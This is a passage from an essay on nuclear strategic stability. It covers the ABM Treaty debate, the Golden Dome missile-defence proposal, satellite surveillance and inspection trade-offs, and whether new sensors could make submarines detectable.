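warheads reaching the attacker's cities = N × [1 − p(1 − m)] × (1 − c)

| Defences in place | Victim's missiles surviving | Warheads reaching the attacker's cities |
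|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 |
| Victim's missiles only, half stopped | 120 | 120 |
| Attacker's cities only, half stopped | 40 | 20 |
| Both, half stopped | 120 | 60 |
| Both, nine-tenths stopped | 184 | 18 |

In *Surprise Attack and Disarmament*, Schelling compares defending Chicago with defending bombers, supposing that the defence forces the enemy to triple the size of its attack. Around Chicago, the only result may be a larger attack. But if the defence protects the bombers, the attack is harder to sneak past the warning system and less likely to prevent retaliation.

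The formula treats the fraction of warheads stopped as fixed, but in practice the number of interceptors is fixed, which makes city defences look worse for stability. Suppose a country has 100 interceptors, each with an even chance of hitting. If a rival fires all 200 of its warheads at the country's cities, the interceptors stop about 50 and about 150 land. If the country strikes first and faces only 40 warheads in return, it can fire two or three interceptors at each, and about seven or eight land. The defence stops a quarter of the warheads in an unprovoked attack but about four-fifths of those fired in retaliation, so it helps the country more if it strikes first.

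### McNamara's case

By the mid-1960s the Soviet Union was building a system of interceptors around Moscow, which NATO called Galosh, and the US Army wanted to build its own system, Nike-X. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, a "thin" version would have covered 15 or 25 American cities and a "thick" one 25 or 50. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, advised President Johnson against building Nike-X, though he thought Congress might "crucify" him for saying so.

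McNamara argued in the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that an American defence would force the Soviet Union to add offensive weapons. The defence would then neither lower the risk of a Soviet attack nor meaningfully reduce the damage from one. He estimated that if the United States spent ten billion dollars on defences and Moscow did nothing, a war that the United States began would kill 70 million people in the Soviet Union and only 15 million Americans. Soviet planners had to allow for an American first strike, so they would add missiles until they could again kill about 80 million Americans. Washington would then have to expand both its defences and its offensive forces, and he expected this cycle to continue for two decades.

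McNamara made the argument public in San Francisco in September 1967. His *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967) set the standard of "assured destruction", the ability to destroy an attacker as a functioning society even after absorbing a surprise attack. A heavy American defence would threaten the Soviet Union's ability to do the same, and he predicted that Moscow would build enough weapons to "cancel out our defensive advantage" (U.S. Department of Defense press release, 1967). But in the same speech he announced a light defence against the few missiles that China might soon have.

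### The Soviet objection

The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, thought the argument was backwards. In London in February 1967, he told reporters that defences save lives and do not cause arms races. In June, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, McNamara explained to Kosygin over lunch why defences were destabilizing. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". He was also offended by an earlier speech in which McNamara had observed that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. Kosygin called this a commercial approach to the problem and, according to the *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, by Read, told Johnson that it still shocked him.

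Kosygin made a stronger point when he refused to discuss defences alone, as the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records. A city defence is most dangerous when its owner can also destroy the other side's missiles. If the attacker in the example could not hit silos, the victim would keep all 200 missiles, and 100 warheads would get through the city defence. Johnson replied that he wanted to discuss both kinds of weapon, and the SALT negotiations later covered both.

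By then both governments had changed position. In 1969 Nixon redirected the American programme from defending cities to defending missile silos, which fit Schelling's criteria much better. The Soviet Union, which had objected to a limit on defences, now pressed for one. McNamara's reasoning may have persuaded Soviet officials, but they also had a more practical motive, since the United States was about to deploy a system with better radars than theirs.

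### What the treaty allowed

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) banned any defence of a whole country and anything that could serve as the base for one. Each side could have two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of land-based missiles. Each site could have a radius of up to 150 kilometres and up to 100 interceptors. The two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart, which kept them from merging into a regional defence, according to Federation of American Scientists commentary.

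The treaty banned interceptors at sea, in the air, in space and on mobile launchers, as well as launchers that could reload rapidly. Neither side could turn anti-aircraft missiles into interceptors or give its system to an ally. The treaty had no end date, but either party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk.

A treaty that followed Schelling's distinction exactly would have banned defences of cities and allowed any number of interceptors around silos. But long-range interceptors and the large radars that guide them can protect both. A country could make extra interceptors fairly quickly and hide them, whereas a large radar takes years to build and is easy to see from space. The treaty therefore limited radars in great detail. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outward, which made them of little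 use for guiding interceptors over the interior. These rules made breakout slow, but they also restricted some defences that would have helped retaliatory forces survive.

In July 1974 the two governments agreed to keep only one site each, with the right to change its location once. The Soviet Union kept its site at Moscow, and the United States kept the one protecting a missile field at Grand Forks, North Dakota. The United States had shut its system down by 1976.

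Neither site could have affected the outcome of a large attack. Even if all 100 American interceptors had hit, they would have stopped only 4 per cent of the 2,500 strategic warheads that the Soviet Union had in 1972. Although the Moscow site protected a city, which looks like the wrong kind of defence, a small defence of a capital may calm a crisis by buying leaders time. The capital contains the people who would order retaliation, and a government that expects to lose them within minutes has a reason to launch early or to let lower commanders decide. The treaty deliberately left the rest of both countries exposed, an arrangement that some strategists now want to copy for AI projects.

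### The case for defending people

Donald Brennan, a mathematician and strategist at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, knew this reasoning well because he had edited the 1961 book that grew out of the *Daedalus* issue on arms control and included Schelling's proposal. By the end of the decade he was the best-known critic of what the reasoning had become. In "The Case for Missile Defense" (*Foreign Affairs*, 1969), he argued that the United States should care more about keeping Americans alive than about being able to kill Russians. Two years later he shortened "mutual assured destruction", a goal he considered mad, to MAD.

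Brennan thought that deterrence could fail through an accident, a misjudgment or a small war that grew. Only defences would then save anyone, and they might save tens of millions. He also thought it perverse for a government that could protect its people to leave them exposed to reassure an enemy. He doubted McNamara's prediction that the Soviet Union would answer every defence with more missiles. The Soviets were spending heavily on their own defences and might prefer to continue. If each country answered the other's interceptors with interceptors, both would become safer.

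An observation in *Strategy, Arms Control, and the Deployment of Defensive Weapons Systems* (Rothenberg, 1967) gives Brennan some support. Once deterrence has failed, a government has little rational motive to destroy the enemy's cities, especially if the enemy has kept weapons in reserve to retaliate. The threat to destroy cities works partly because an attacker cannot count on its victim to stay rational. Rothenberg also examined whether mutual defence could replace deterrence and so remove the need for this threat.

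The last row of the table shows the strongest version of Brennan's case. If both sides can stop nine-tenths of all warheads, striking first reduces the retaliation only from 20 warheads to 18, so there is almost nothing to gain by going first. If each side fired all 200 of its missiles at the other's cities, 20 warheads would land on each country instead of 200. This arrangement is very stable by Schelling's criteria. It could also make deep cuts in offensive missiles safer, since a cheater could do little with a few hidden missiles.

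Brennan's world would be difficult to reach. If one country has such a defence before its rival does, it can strike first and face about four warheads in return. The rival therefore has a strong reason to build more missiles before the defence is ready, or to build decoys, which may be even cheaper. Brennan's world also needs defences far better than anyone has built.

### Why the experts disagreed

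Gavin takes a third view, that the Soviet system was too poor to matter. Few American experts expected Galosh to work, and the United States had much easier ways to counter it than a politically difficult treaty. He suggests Washington might have done better to encourage Moscow to waste its money. McNamara's own figures support him. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and 400 of them would have destroyed over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. If all the alert weapons had survived a first strike, a defence would have had to stop more than 80 per cent of them to let fewer than 400 through.

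The United States still reacted to Galosh. McNamara said in 1967 that American missiles and bombers already carried devices to get them past Soviet defences, and officials justified MIRVs partly as a way to overwhelm interceptors. Those MIRVs later made silos on both sides harder to protect. Gavin is probably right that Galosh gave the Soviet Union no serious reason to strike first, but it contributed to the arms race.

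McNamara, Brennan and Gavin could all have accepted Schelling's questions and still given different answers, because the questions require forecasts. In McNamara's figures, a defence cuts American deaths in a war from 80 million to 15 million, which reduces the expected number of deaths unless the defence also makes war more than five times as likely. Brennan could therefore have conceded that defences carried some risk and still wanted them. But if the Soviet Union adds enough missiles to kill 80 million again, the defence saves nobody, and even a slight increase in the chance of war raises the expected number of deaths. If the interceptors do not work and both sides know it, the main loss is money. In 1967 nobody could show which forecast was right, because nobody had tested the interceptors against a real attack or knew how the Soviet Union would respond.

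Better forecasts would not have ended the argument, because it also depended on whether preventing a war mattered more than limiting its violence. Schelling allowed for this in a footnote to his 1960 chapter, where he wrote that the value of protecting civilians also depended on other dangers, such as a limited war or mischief by a third country.

### After the treaty

On 13 December 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty. He argued that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against third parties, specifically terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles. The withdrawal took effect six months later, and Atomic Archive reports that construction of a site in Alaska began within days.

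The resulting system has a few dozen interceptors in Alaska and California. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, by Lamb and Grego (2026), cites an American Physical Society study which found that, even with planned improvements, the system is unlikely to reliably stop more than a small number of missiles carrying only simple countermeasures in the next 15 years. The system could do very little against Russia's arsenal.

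Russia and China still prepared for better American defences. In 2018 President Putin announced several new weapons in direct response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, including a manoeuvring glide warhead, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo that can cross an ocean. In 2021 China tested a weapon that travels part of the way around the Earth before it descends, and could therefore approach the United States from the south, away from most American warning radars. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, argue that the withdrawal gave both countries a powerful incentive to develop such weapons faster.

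It is uncertain how much of this the withdrawal caused, because governments tend to blame a rival for weapons they wanted anyway. China has also had reason to worry about American missiles that can destroy its silos. Soviet engineers were working on gliding warheads in the 1980s, long before the United States left the treaty. But they were trying to defeat the space-based defences Reagan had proposed, so their work is evidence that defences provoke new offensive weapons.

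The new weapons also differ in how much they harm stability. A torpedo that takes many hours to arrive is too slow to destroy missiles before launch, so it is close to Schelling's pure strike-back weapon. A warhead that avoids warning radars is worse, because it could destroy bombers or kill leaders without warning.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence of the United States, soon named Golden Dome, against missiles of every kind from any enemy, including Russia and China. His order called for interceptors in orbit, which the ABM Treaty had banned, to hit rockets while their engines were still burning. It also called for further work on destroying missiles before launch. Success at both would raise p and c together in the formula above, and Russian or Chinese planners could hardly distinguish that from preparation for a first strike.

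Orbiting interceptors are expensive because each satellite in low orbit passes over a launch site in a few minutes, so most of them are out of reach at any given moment. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Lair, Lewis and Stein, 2026) estimates that a useful constellation would need several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors, depending largely on how long the enemy's rockets burn. The estimate uses a method that Canavan and the physicist Edward Teller developed in 1990. The satellites also fall out of orbit and need replacing. Cheap commercial launches have made such a constellation far more practical than it was in 1990, but Lair, Lewis and Stein judge that Russia and China could easily field effective countermeasures.

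*Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System*, published by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in May 2026, estimates that a system like the one in Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* (2026) reports that the CBO assumed 7,800 interceptors in orbit, able to engage only ten targets at once, and that these interceptors accounted for more than 60 per cent of the total. That is over $70 billion for each missile they could engage at once. An enemy could exceed this layer's capacity by launching an eleventh missile at the same moment, so McNamara's point that offence is cheaper than defence still applies strongly to it.

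Other estimates vary widely. NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reports that Trump had earlier put the cost at $175 billion. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, now says $185 billion. Wilkins (2026), in *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome*, cites an American Enterprise Institute estimate of $3.6 trillion. Guetlein complains that outsiders multiply the cost of old systems, but the Pentagon refused to brief the CBO on its design, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The most likely explanation for the gap between his figure and the CBO's is that the Pentagon plans to build much less than the order describes.

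Guetlein gave the first public details in September 2026. The first stage, due in 2028, will connect existing systems to protect against an attack on the country's leaders or one by a state such as North Korea. The second, due in 2035, depends on new technology. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for the orbiting interceptors, and flight tests begin in 2027. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, but the next round of funding is in doubt. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Senate appropriators criticised the Pentagon in November for requesting only $398 million through the regular budget and $17.1 billion through a one-time bill. They proposed adding $9.4 billion and asked for an independent cost estimate.

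Lamb and Grego think Golden Dome can be both ineffective and dangerous, which is the opposite of Gavin's conclusion about Galosh. They argue that rivals respond to what a defence might become, and the programme's huge budget and aim of stopping every missile give them many possible capabilities to consider. Russia can add warheads to its existing missiles now that New START has expired. Interceptors that must hit a rocket within minutes of launch would also leave people very little time to decide whether an alarm was real. The satellites would be vulnerable to attack, and an enemy planning to fire missiles would want to destroy them first.

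Supporters of missile defence have some good arguments that do not depend on stopping a full Russian attack. Tom Karako, a missile-defence specialist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that an enemy could now strike the United States with long-range conventional weapons, and might achieve a strategic effect without triggering nuclear retaliation. Threatening to destroy cities in response to such an attack is not very believable, so a defence could prevent an attack that the threat of retaliation cannot. Others want protection from an accidental launch, or from a small strike meant to frighten Washington into giving way. Protecting leaders from a surprise attack may even calm a crisis, as the defence of Moscow might have done.

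A defence that can stop a small attack can also stop weak retaliation. Lamb and Grego cite an estimate that a limited strike by Russia or China might involve a dozen missiles with 60 warheads. China had about 600 warheads in 2024, and if an American first strike destroyed nine-tenths of them, 60 would be left. A defence that could stop the limited strike could therefore stop China's retaliation, and China has to plan for that whatever the United States intends. Local defences of command posts and bomber bases raise this problem much less than interceptors in orbit, which can attack a missile whatever its target.

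## Rules on watching and hiding: satellites, inspection and submarines

A government can make its rival's missiles safer or more exposed by changing how much it can see of them, even if no weapons are added or removed. Rules about satellites, inspectors or hunting submarines are hard to describe in terms of "more" or "fewer", and their effect depends heavily on what the technology of the time can do.

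Schelling expected judgments about surveillance and warning systems to go out of date quickly. He imagined a "friendly warning satellite" that a year later looks like "a vicious targeting aid", and a warning network, built to reassure both sides, that turns out to raise too many false alarms. The reasons for an agreement on such systems might no longer hold by the time negotiators finish it.

The United States recovered its first photographs from orbit in August 1960. The early satellites dropped their film by parachute, so analysts saw it days or weeks later, too late to warn of an attack. But the photographs let them count missiles, and by the autumn of 1961 they knew that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Americans had feared. This removed one reason for an arms race. It also made a first strike easier to imagine, and the first-strike plan that Washington studied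 during that year's Berlin crisis depended on knowing how small and exposed the Soviet force was. From about 1970, American infrared satellites could detect the heat of a missile launch, which gave a defender up to half an hour's warning but was little help to an attacker choosing targets. A ban on "reconnaissance satellites" would have covered both the photographic and the infrared satellites, although their effects were nearly opposite.

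Photographs of silos also became more dangerous as missiles became more accurate. Knowing a silo's exact position is of little use to an attacker whose missiles miss by several miles, as they did in the 1950s, but of great use to one whose missiles miss by 100 metres. No rule about satellites could have prevented this improvement in missile guidance. Still, a year was too pessimistic in this case. Both superpowers had good reason to tolerate photographic satellites for decades, because they needed them to check the launcher freeze of 1972 and because their submarines did not depend on keeping silo positions secret.

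### Open Skies

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. If neither side could prepare an attack unseen, neither could count on surprise, and both would be less tempted to strike. Khrushchev dismissed the idea as spying. He also had a military reason to refuse, since secrecy protected Soviet bases much more than American ones, many of which were on public maps. The next year, the United States began photographing the Soviet Union from U-2 aircraft without permission, and it continued until a Soviet missile brought one down in May 1960.

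By then Schelling thought that photographs of troop movements were obsolete as a safeguard against nuclear attack. Hydrogen bombs had reduced the number of aircraft an attacker needed, and missiles had cut the time between the first preparations and the explosions. Inspectors would have to watch every base and send trustworthy reports within hours, eventually within minutes, without raising false alarms. He saw more promise in combining inspection with limits on where forces could go. If observers cannot follow every bomber and submarine, the two sides can agree to gather these forces where they are easier to watch.

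President George H. W. Bush revived Eisenhower's idea in 1989, and NATO and former Warsaw Pact countries signed the Open Skies Treaty in 1992. It took effect in 2002 and eventually had 34 members. Each had to accept a quota of unarmed flights over its whole territory at 72 hours' notice. The cameras could show details as small as 30 centimetres, enough to distinguish a tank from a truck, and any member could buy copies of the pictures. The notice period was too long for the flights to catch a missile attack, but it left too little time to hide an army. The flights were most valuable to countries without their own satellites.

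The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, in *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, lists Open Skies among several abandoned treaties that had made the security environment more predictable. The United States withdrew in November 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia. Russia left in December 2021 and invaded Ukraine two months later. Commercial satellites had photographed the buildup for months, and newspapers had printed the pictures. The loss of surprise did not stop the attack, which counts against Eisenhower's hope that observation would deter. It counts less against Schelling's narrower version, because Russia was not trying to destroy a nuclear force before it could retaliate.

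### Leaving satellites alone

In 1960, Schelling wondered whether the superpowers would develop a tradition of not attacking each other's reconnaissance satellites, and they did. The Soviet Union argued at the United Nations in 1962 that spying from orbit was illegal, but dropped the objection the following year, by which time it had its own photographic satellites.

The agreements of 1972 turned this tacit restraint into a written rule. They allowed each side to use its "national technical means of verification", a phrase that covered satellites without mentioning them. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's means or impede verification by deliberate concealment. Later treaties on strategic weapons, up to New START, repeated these promises.

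Now that New START has expired, the United States and Russia may still leave each other's satellites alone out of self-interest, since each would lose a great deal if the other began blinding them. But a laser or jammer can disable a satellite for a few minutes, and its owner may not know whether the cause was an enemy or a fault. A ban on all interference is therefore a poor tacit limit. A ban on destroying satellites is much clearer, although it permits most of the interference that would matter in a crisis.

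### When inspection supplies targets

The rule against concealment can make a retaliatory force easier to attack. Schelling foresaw that missiles would become so accurate that no amount of concrete could protect a silo. The force would then have to move or hide, and inspectors who always knew where it was would be giving its enemy targets.

Inspectors might also learn about temporary weaknesses. High winds once grounded a very large part of the B-36 bombers, which were then the main American retaliatory force. It would have mattered a great deal whether Moscow knew the days when this happened or only that it could happen.

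In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) built a mathematical model of this conflict. One country, B, may arm in secret. Its rival, A, can respond by attacking or by arming too, or the two can agree that B will get better terms in their dispute if it does not arm. For the agreement to last, A must be likely enough to detect cheating to deter B, but must not learn so much that it would do better to go to war and use the information.

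Suppose A and B are in a dispute worth 100 points. In a conflict, B would get 40 points if it had not armed and 70 if it had. A would get 56 if it acted before B armed. Conflict at that stage would therefore waste 4 points, and an agreement can offer B at most those 4 points as a reward for complying. B loses one point each time it tries to arm, and each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success.

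A secret attempt is worth two points to B on average: a tenth of the 30 points it would gain, minus the cost. If the attempt succeeds, A finds out at once, and if it fails, A detects it with probability τ. Either way B loses its reward. Cheating does not pay if

4 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) ≥ 2

so A must detect at least 44 per cent of failed attempts. If satellites and spies can do that, A needs no inspectors.

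If A does need inspectors, B has to consider what else they will see. B could expel them and try to arm openly, which is worth about 42 points to B (a one-in-ten chance of 70 and a nine-in-ten chance of 40, minus one). That leaves at most 58 for A. If inspections raise A's expected payoff in a conflict from 56 points to 60, no division of the stakes will satisfy both countries. The agreement then fails, even though inspectors would catch every violation and both countries would do better under an agreement than in the conflict that follows without one. These figures are illustrative and leave out the model's small discount for later gains.

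Coe and Vaynman find that an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspection revealed only whether B was complying. They find that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, which fits Schelling's argument for high missile ceilings. Monitoring is also harder to combine with security when there is little to inspect, as Weisiger notes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*. Locating ten missiles exposes half of a twenty-missile force but hardly helps an attacker facing a thousand.

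### Battleships, palaces and missile factories

The model predicts which weapons governments will manage to limit, and Coe and Vaynman compare its predictions with three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to detect cheating. Aircraft factories and conscripts could switch quickly from civilian to military roles, and monitoring them would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspectors partly because its military stocks were so low. One minister worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which relied on a British promise of help against Germany.

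Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's most disturbing case. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes to develop nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it continued to obstruct the inspectors. The agency that had hidden those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam refused access mainly to protect himself, and that American officials took the refusal as evidence of hidden weapons. They conclude that without this trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting himself, the war of 2003 would have been avoided. That conclusion is too strong, because Saddam planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, and a government already trying to remove him might not have been satisfied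 by proof that he had disarmed.

Their Cold War evidence is mixed. The United States proposed a freeze on missile numbers in 1964 and failed to get one, but a similar freeze succeeded in 1972, which they attribute to better satellites. Satellites were certainly necessary, but the missile balance had also changed. A freeze in 1964 would have kept the Soviet Union far behind, whereas by 1972 it had more land-based launchers than the United States.

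The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated a class of land-based missiles, is a better example. The missiles travelled on trucks, often at night, so satellites alone could not verify the ban. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. In the second round, it proposed intrusive inspection of a single production plant, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. By then Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power, and the Soviet leadership had decided that its generals exaggerated the danger of inspections. New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) suggests that the uncertainty that comes with a new leader or domestic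 unrest can itself make arms control possible.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the three sets of arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. This share shows that the cases were important but does not measure how much of that arming the trade-off caused.

The 1991 START treaty dealt with the same conflict for long-range mobile missiles by letting each side count the other's launchers but not track them. Up to seven times a year, each side could ask the other to open the roofs of its missile garages so that satellites could see the launchers inside, which were then free to drive away. The rival learned how many missiles there were and where they had been that day, which was enough to detect a large violation but not to plan an attack for the following week.

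Better sensors can also help by giving a country the information it needs without on-site inspections. But technology may help the side that hides, too. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) describes tools that make secret nuclear programmes easier, such as advanced simulation, and tools that expose them, such as AI that searches satellite images and trade records for anomalies. It leaves open whether detection can keep up, partly because the agencies that would use the new detection tools are slow to adopt them.

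### Proving innocence

Inspection usually means looking for evidence of cheating, but Schelling pointed out that it can also help a truthful government prove it is telling the truth. In peacetime, inspectors who find nothing after a long and careful search may conclude that there is probably nothing to find. In a crisis there is no time for such a search. If Moscow wrongly believes that an American attack has begun, the United States needs to show Moscow quickly where the American bombers are.

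The two tasks call for different equipment. It is very hard to build a radar that catches every aircraft trying to slip past it, but much easier to build one that recognises an aircraft whose pilot wants to be seen. In a crisis, each side might deliberately fly its bombers within view of the other's radar. Schelling therefore wanted inspection systems with spare capacity. If a test-ban treaty put inspectors with radios and instruments on each side's territory, he thought their governments should consider beforehand how they could help in an emergency unrelated to testing.

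A side that is not planning an attack has every reason to help prove it, which makes its cooperation valuable, but the proof can leave its forces more vulnerable. A government that proves its bombers are on the runway also shows that they are easy to destroy. A missile submarine is the extreme case, because its captain can prove that it is not approaching the enemy's coast only by revealing its position, which gives up the protection that makes it useful.

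We can learn little about this danger from the main version of Coe and Vaynman's model, because it assumes that A never receives false evidence of cheating. Coe and Vaynman note that a modest number of false alarms would not change the results much, but that an agreement becomes harder to sustain as the number grows. In Schelling's crisis, a single false alarm may be enough.

Governments have made some progress with simple measures. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at least a day before launching a long-range ballistic missile. The notice makes a test easier to recognise as a test and reveals little that an attacker could use.

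### Searching for submarines and hoping not to find them

A submarine on patrol is hard to attack mainly because it is hard to find. When the first American missile submarines were about to enter service, Schelling thought they would be reassuring weapons for both sides to have if they proved undetectable and reliable, because their crews would never need to fire first to be able to fire at all.

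He even argued that Americans should perhaps not want to be the only ones with such submarines. If the United States did not intend to strike first, it would benefit from the Soviets being confident that their own force was safe.

The US Navy had to look for ways of detecting submarines, because the Soviet Union might find one first and because the research would help make American submarines quieter. But Schelling thought Americans should also hope that no such method existed. He compared the search to checking a contract for loopholes when the other party cannot be trusted. Both sides look as hard as they can, even though they are better off if there are no loopholes.

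Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, writes that American missile submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean to hide in and usually patrol alone. Russian and Chinese ones are easier to detect and leave from ports near American allies, so they tend to stay in "bastions", areas of sea close to home where ships, aircraft and mines can protect them. In 1986 the US Navy openly planned to send attack submarines into the Soviet bastions during a war. It no longer emphasises such threats in public, though some officers have hinted at them. Its attack submarine fleet fell from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

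### Limits on the hunters

Schelling thought the two sides might develop tacit zones and traffic rules for submarines, and he wanted them to keep refraining from secret undersea fighting in peacetime. Later specialists proposed more definite limits, including sanctuaries where neither side would hunt missile submarines, a ban on trailing them continuously and ceilings on attack submarines. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union asked for zones free of anti-submarine activity. The United States, which was much better at hunting submarines, did not agree.

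Such limits do well on several of Schelling's questions because they help retaliatory forces survive and make striking first less rewarding, but they are vulnerable to cheating. If a government agrees to keep its submarines in a sanctuary of one million square kilometres instead of an ocean of 30 million, a rival that breaks the agreement has only a thirtieth of the area to search. Nobody can easily check whether an attack submarine is following a missile submarine either, since both are hidden.

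The ships and sensors used to hunt submarines also protect merchant ships and aircraft carriers, which would be exposed if a navy gave up the hunt. In a war over Taiwan, American forces pursuing Chinese attack submarines might sink a missile submarine by mistake, or make Beijing fear that they intended to. Stefanick cites a recommendation that Washington consider limiting its operations against Chinese missile submarines and accept some loss of conventional advantage as a result. The United States could do this alone, which would avoid the problem of verification, but the limits might not reassure Beijing if it could not see them being followed.

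According to an article in The Strategist, an Australian policy site, restraint in deploying anti-submarine forces may have to replace older arms-control tools as states build missile defences and give up negotiated ceilings. Such restraint is hard to observe, which would make it difficult to rely on so heavily.

### Whether the oceans are becoming transparent

The urgency of these limits depends on whether new technology will expose submarines. BASIC, a British research group, traces fears of "transparent oceans" to the 1970s and 1980s. Those fears have proved wrong so far, but this is only modestly reassuring because one successful detection method would be enough to expose submarines.

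The most direct recent study, Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), found that of the technologies featured in the debate, only the use of AI to process passive sonar improves detection. Passive sonar listens for a submarine's noise without sending out sound. Sanchez expects gradual gains and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) likewise concludes that, despite AI, physics keeps the seas far from transparent for now.

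Magnetic sensors show why a large technical advance may make little practical difference. A submarine slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion weakens with the cube of the distance. Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, calculates that a sensor ten times as sensitive would detect a submarine only slightly more than twice as far away. If today's sensor can detect a submarine 500 metres away, watching 30 million square kilometres at once would take about 38 million sensors. It would still take about 8 million of the better sensors, and natural magnetic noise would cause many of their alarms.

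Sound travels much farther than a magnetic disturbance, but submarines have become so quiet that, as Stefanick notes, nuclear-powered ones occasionally collide. No algorithm can recover a signal drowned out by background noise, and an enemy can add noise and decoys. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warmer oceans will shorten sonar range in most of the areas it studied. Underwater drones could carry more sensors to sea, but they have trouble reporting what they find because radio hardly penetrates seawater. O'Connor (2026), in *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk*, quotes a Brookings specialist on the "basic problems of physics" that limit their range, speed and communications. The US Navy's large Orca drone is about five years behind schedule.

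Stefanick adds that new sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than in a distant ocean. China could line its own bastions with them long before it could cover the Pacific, so the technology is more likely to protect missile submarines than to expose them. Horowitz (2026), testifying on China's "Transparent Oceans" programme, judged that China wanted to challenge American submarines but could not yet do so, and warned that public information was limited. Submarines seem hard to counter elsewhere too. Allison (2026), in *First Sea Lord admits allies struggling with Russian subs*, reports that the head of the Royal Navy said Britain and its allies were having difficulty containing Russian submarines. This difficulty is dangerous for convoys, but Schelling would have found it somewhat reassuring where the submarines carry nuclear missiles.

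Other experts disagree. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warn in the subtitle of *Transparent Oceans?* that the task of countering detection "may be insuperable". Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering, expects AI to end the submarine's invisibility. He thinks this might increase stability by making surprise attacks harder, or reduce it as nations raced to stay hidden. The increase is doubtful for missile submarines, which contribute to stability mainly because nobody can find them. The South China Morning Post reports a Chinese study in which an AI-directed hunting system cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5 per cent. The study comes from a helicopter institute, and helicopters search small areas, so its result bears more on escaping a hunt already under way than on finding a submarine somewhere in an ocean.

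A disarming strike would also have to destroy nearly every submarine at about the same time. If ten are at sea and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of sinking each, its chance of sinking all ten is only about 35 per cent. This assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. But a new way of detecting submarines might expose the whole fleet at once, and its owner might not know until the attack.

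The reassuring forecasts cover about 20 years or more, but a submarine under construction now may serve for 40. They are more convincing about known methods than about how fast research will advance. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, navies would see a century's worth of progress, at today's pace, by 2040. The laws that govern sound and magnetism in water would still apply, but faster research might make huge numbers of sensors affordable or revive ideas that experts had set aside. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos* (2026) revisits one such idea, detecting antineutrinos from a submarine's reactor. A Cold War study was rather negative about it, but detectors have improved since.

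### Missiles on trucks

Mobile missiles on land are harder to hide than submarines. Fetter and Sankaran warn in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (2024) that new technologies could together make persistent surveillance possible. Radar satellites can take images through cloud and in darkness, and AI can search those images much faster than human analysts can.

A mobile launcher can move after an attacker has found it. During a missile's 30-minute flight, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could end up anywhere within about 1,250 square kilometres, if roads allow. The attacker has to keep watching the truck and redirect the warhead in flight, or fire from close enough that the truck has no time to move. The truck's owner can counter the tracking with tunnels, decoys and jamming, or by destroying the satellites.

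Schelling suggested in 1960 that if both sides wanted mobile missiles to stay hidden on their railways, they could agree to give up certain kinds of surveillance. Such an agreement is harder now because the same satellite images can be used to count missiles, warn of an attack and track launchers, depending on how often the satellite passes and what software analyses the images. Inspectors could not easily tell the owner's intended use from the satellite itself. Letting each side shoot down whatever it considered a tracking satellite would not help, since the other side might lose its warning of an attack when it most feared one.

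## Whether unstable weapons have caused wars

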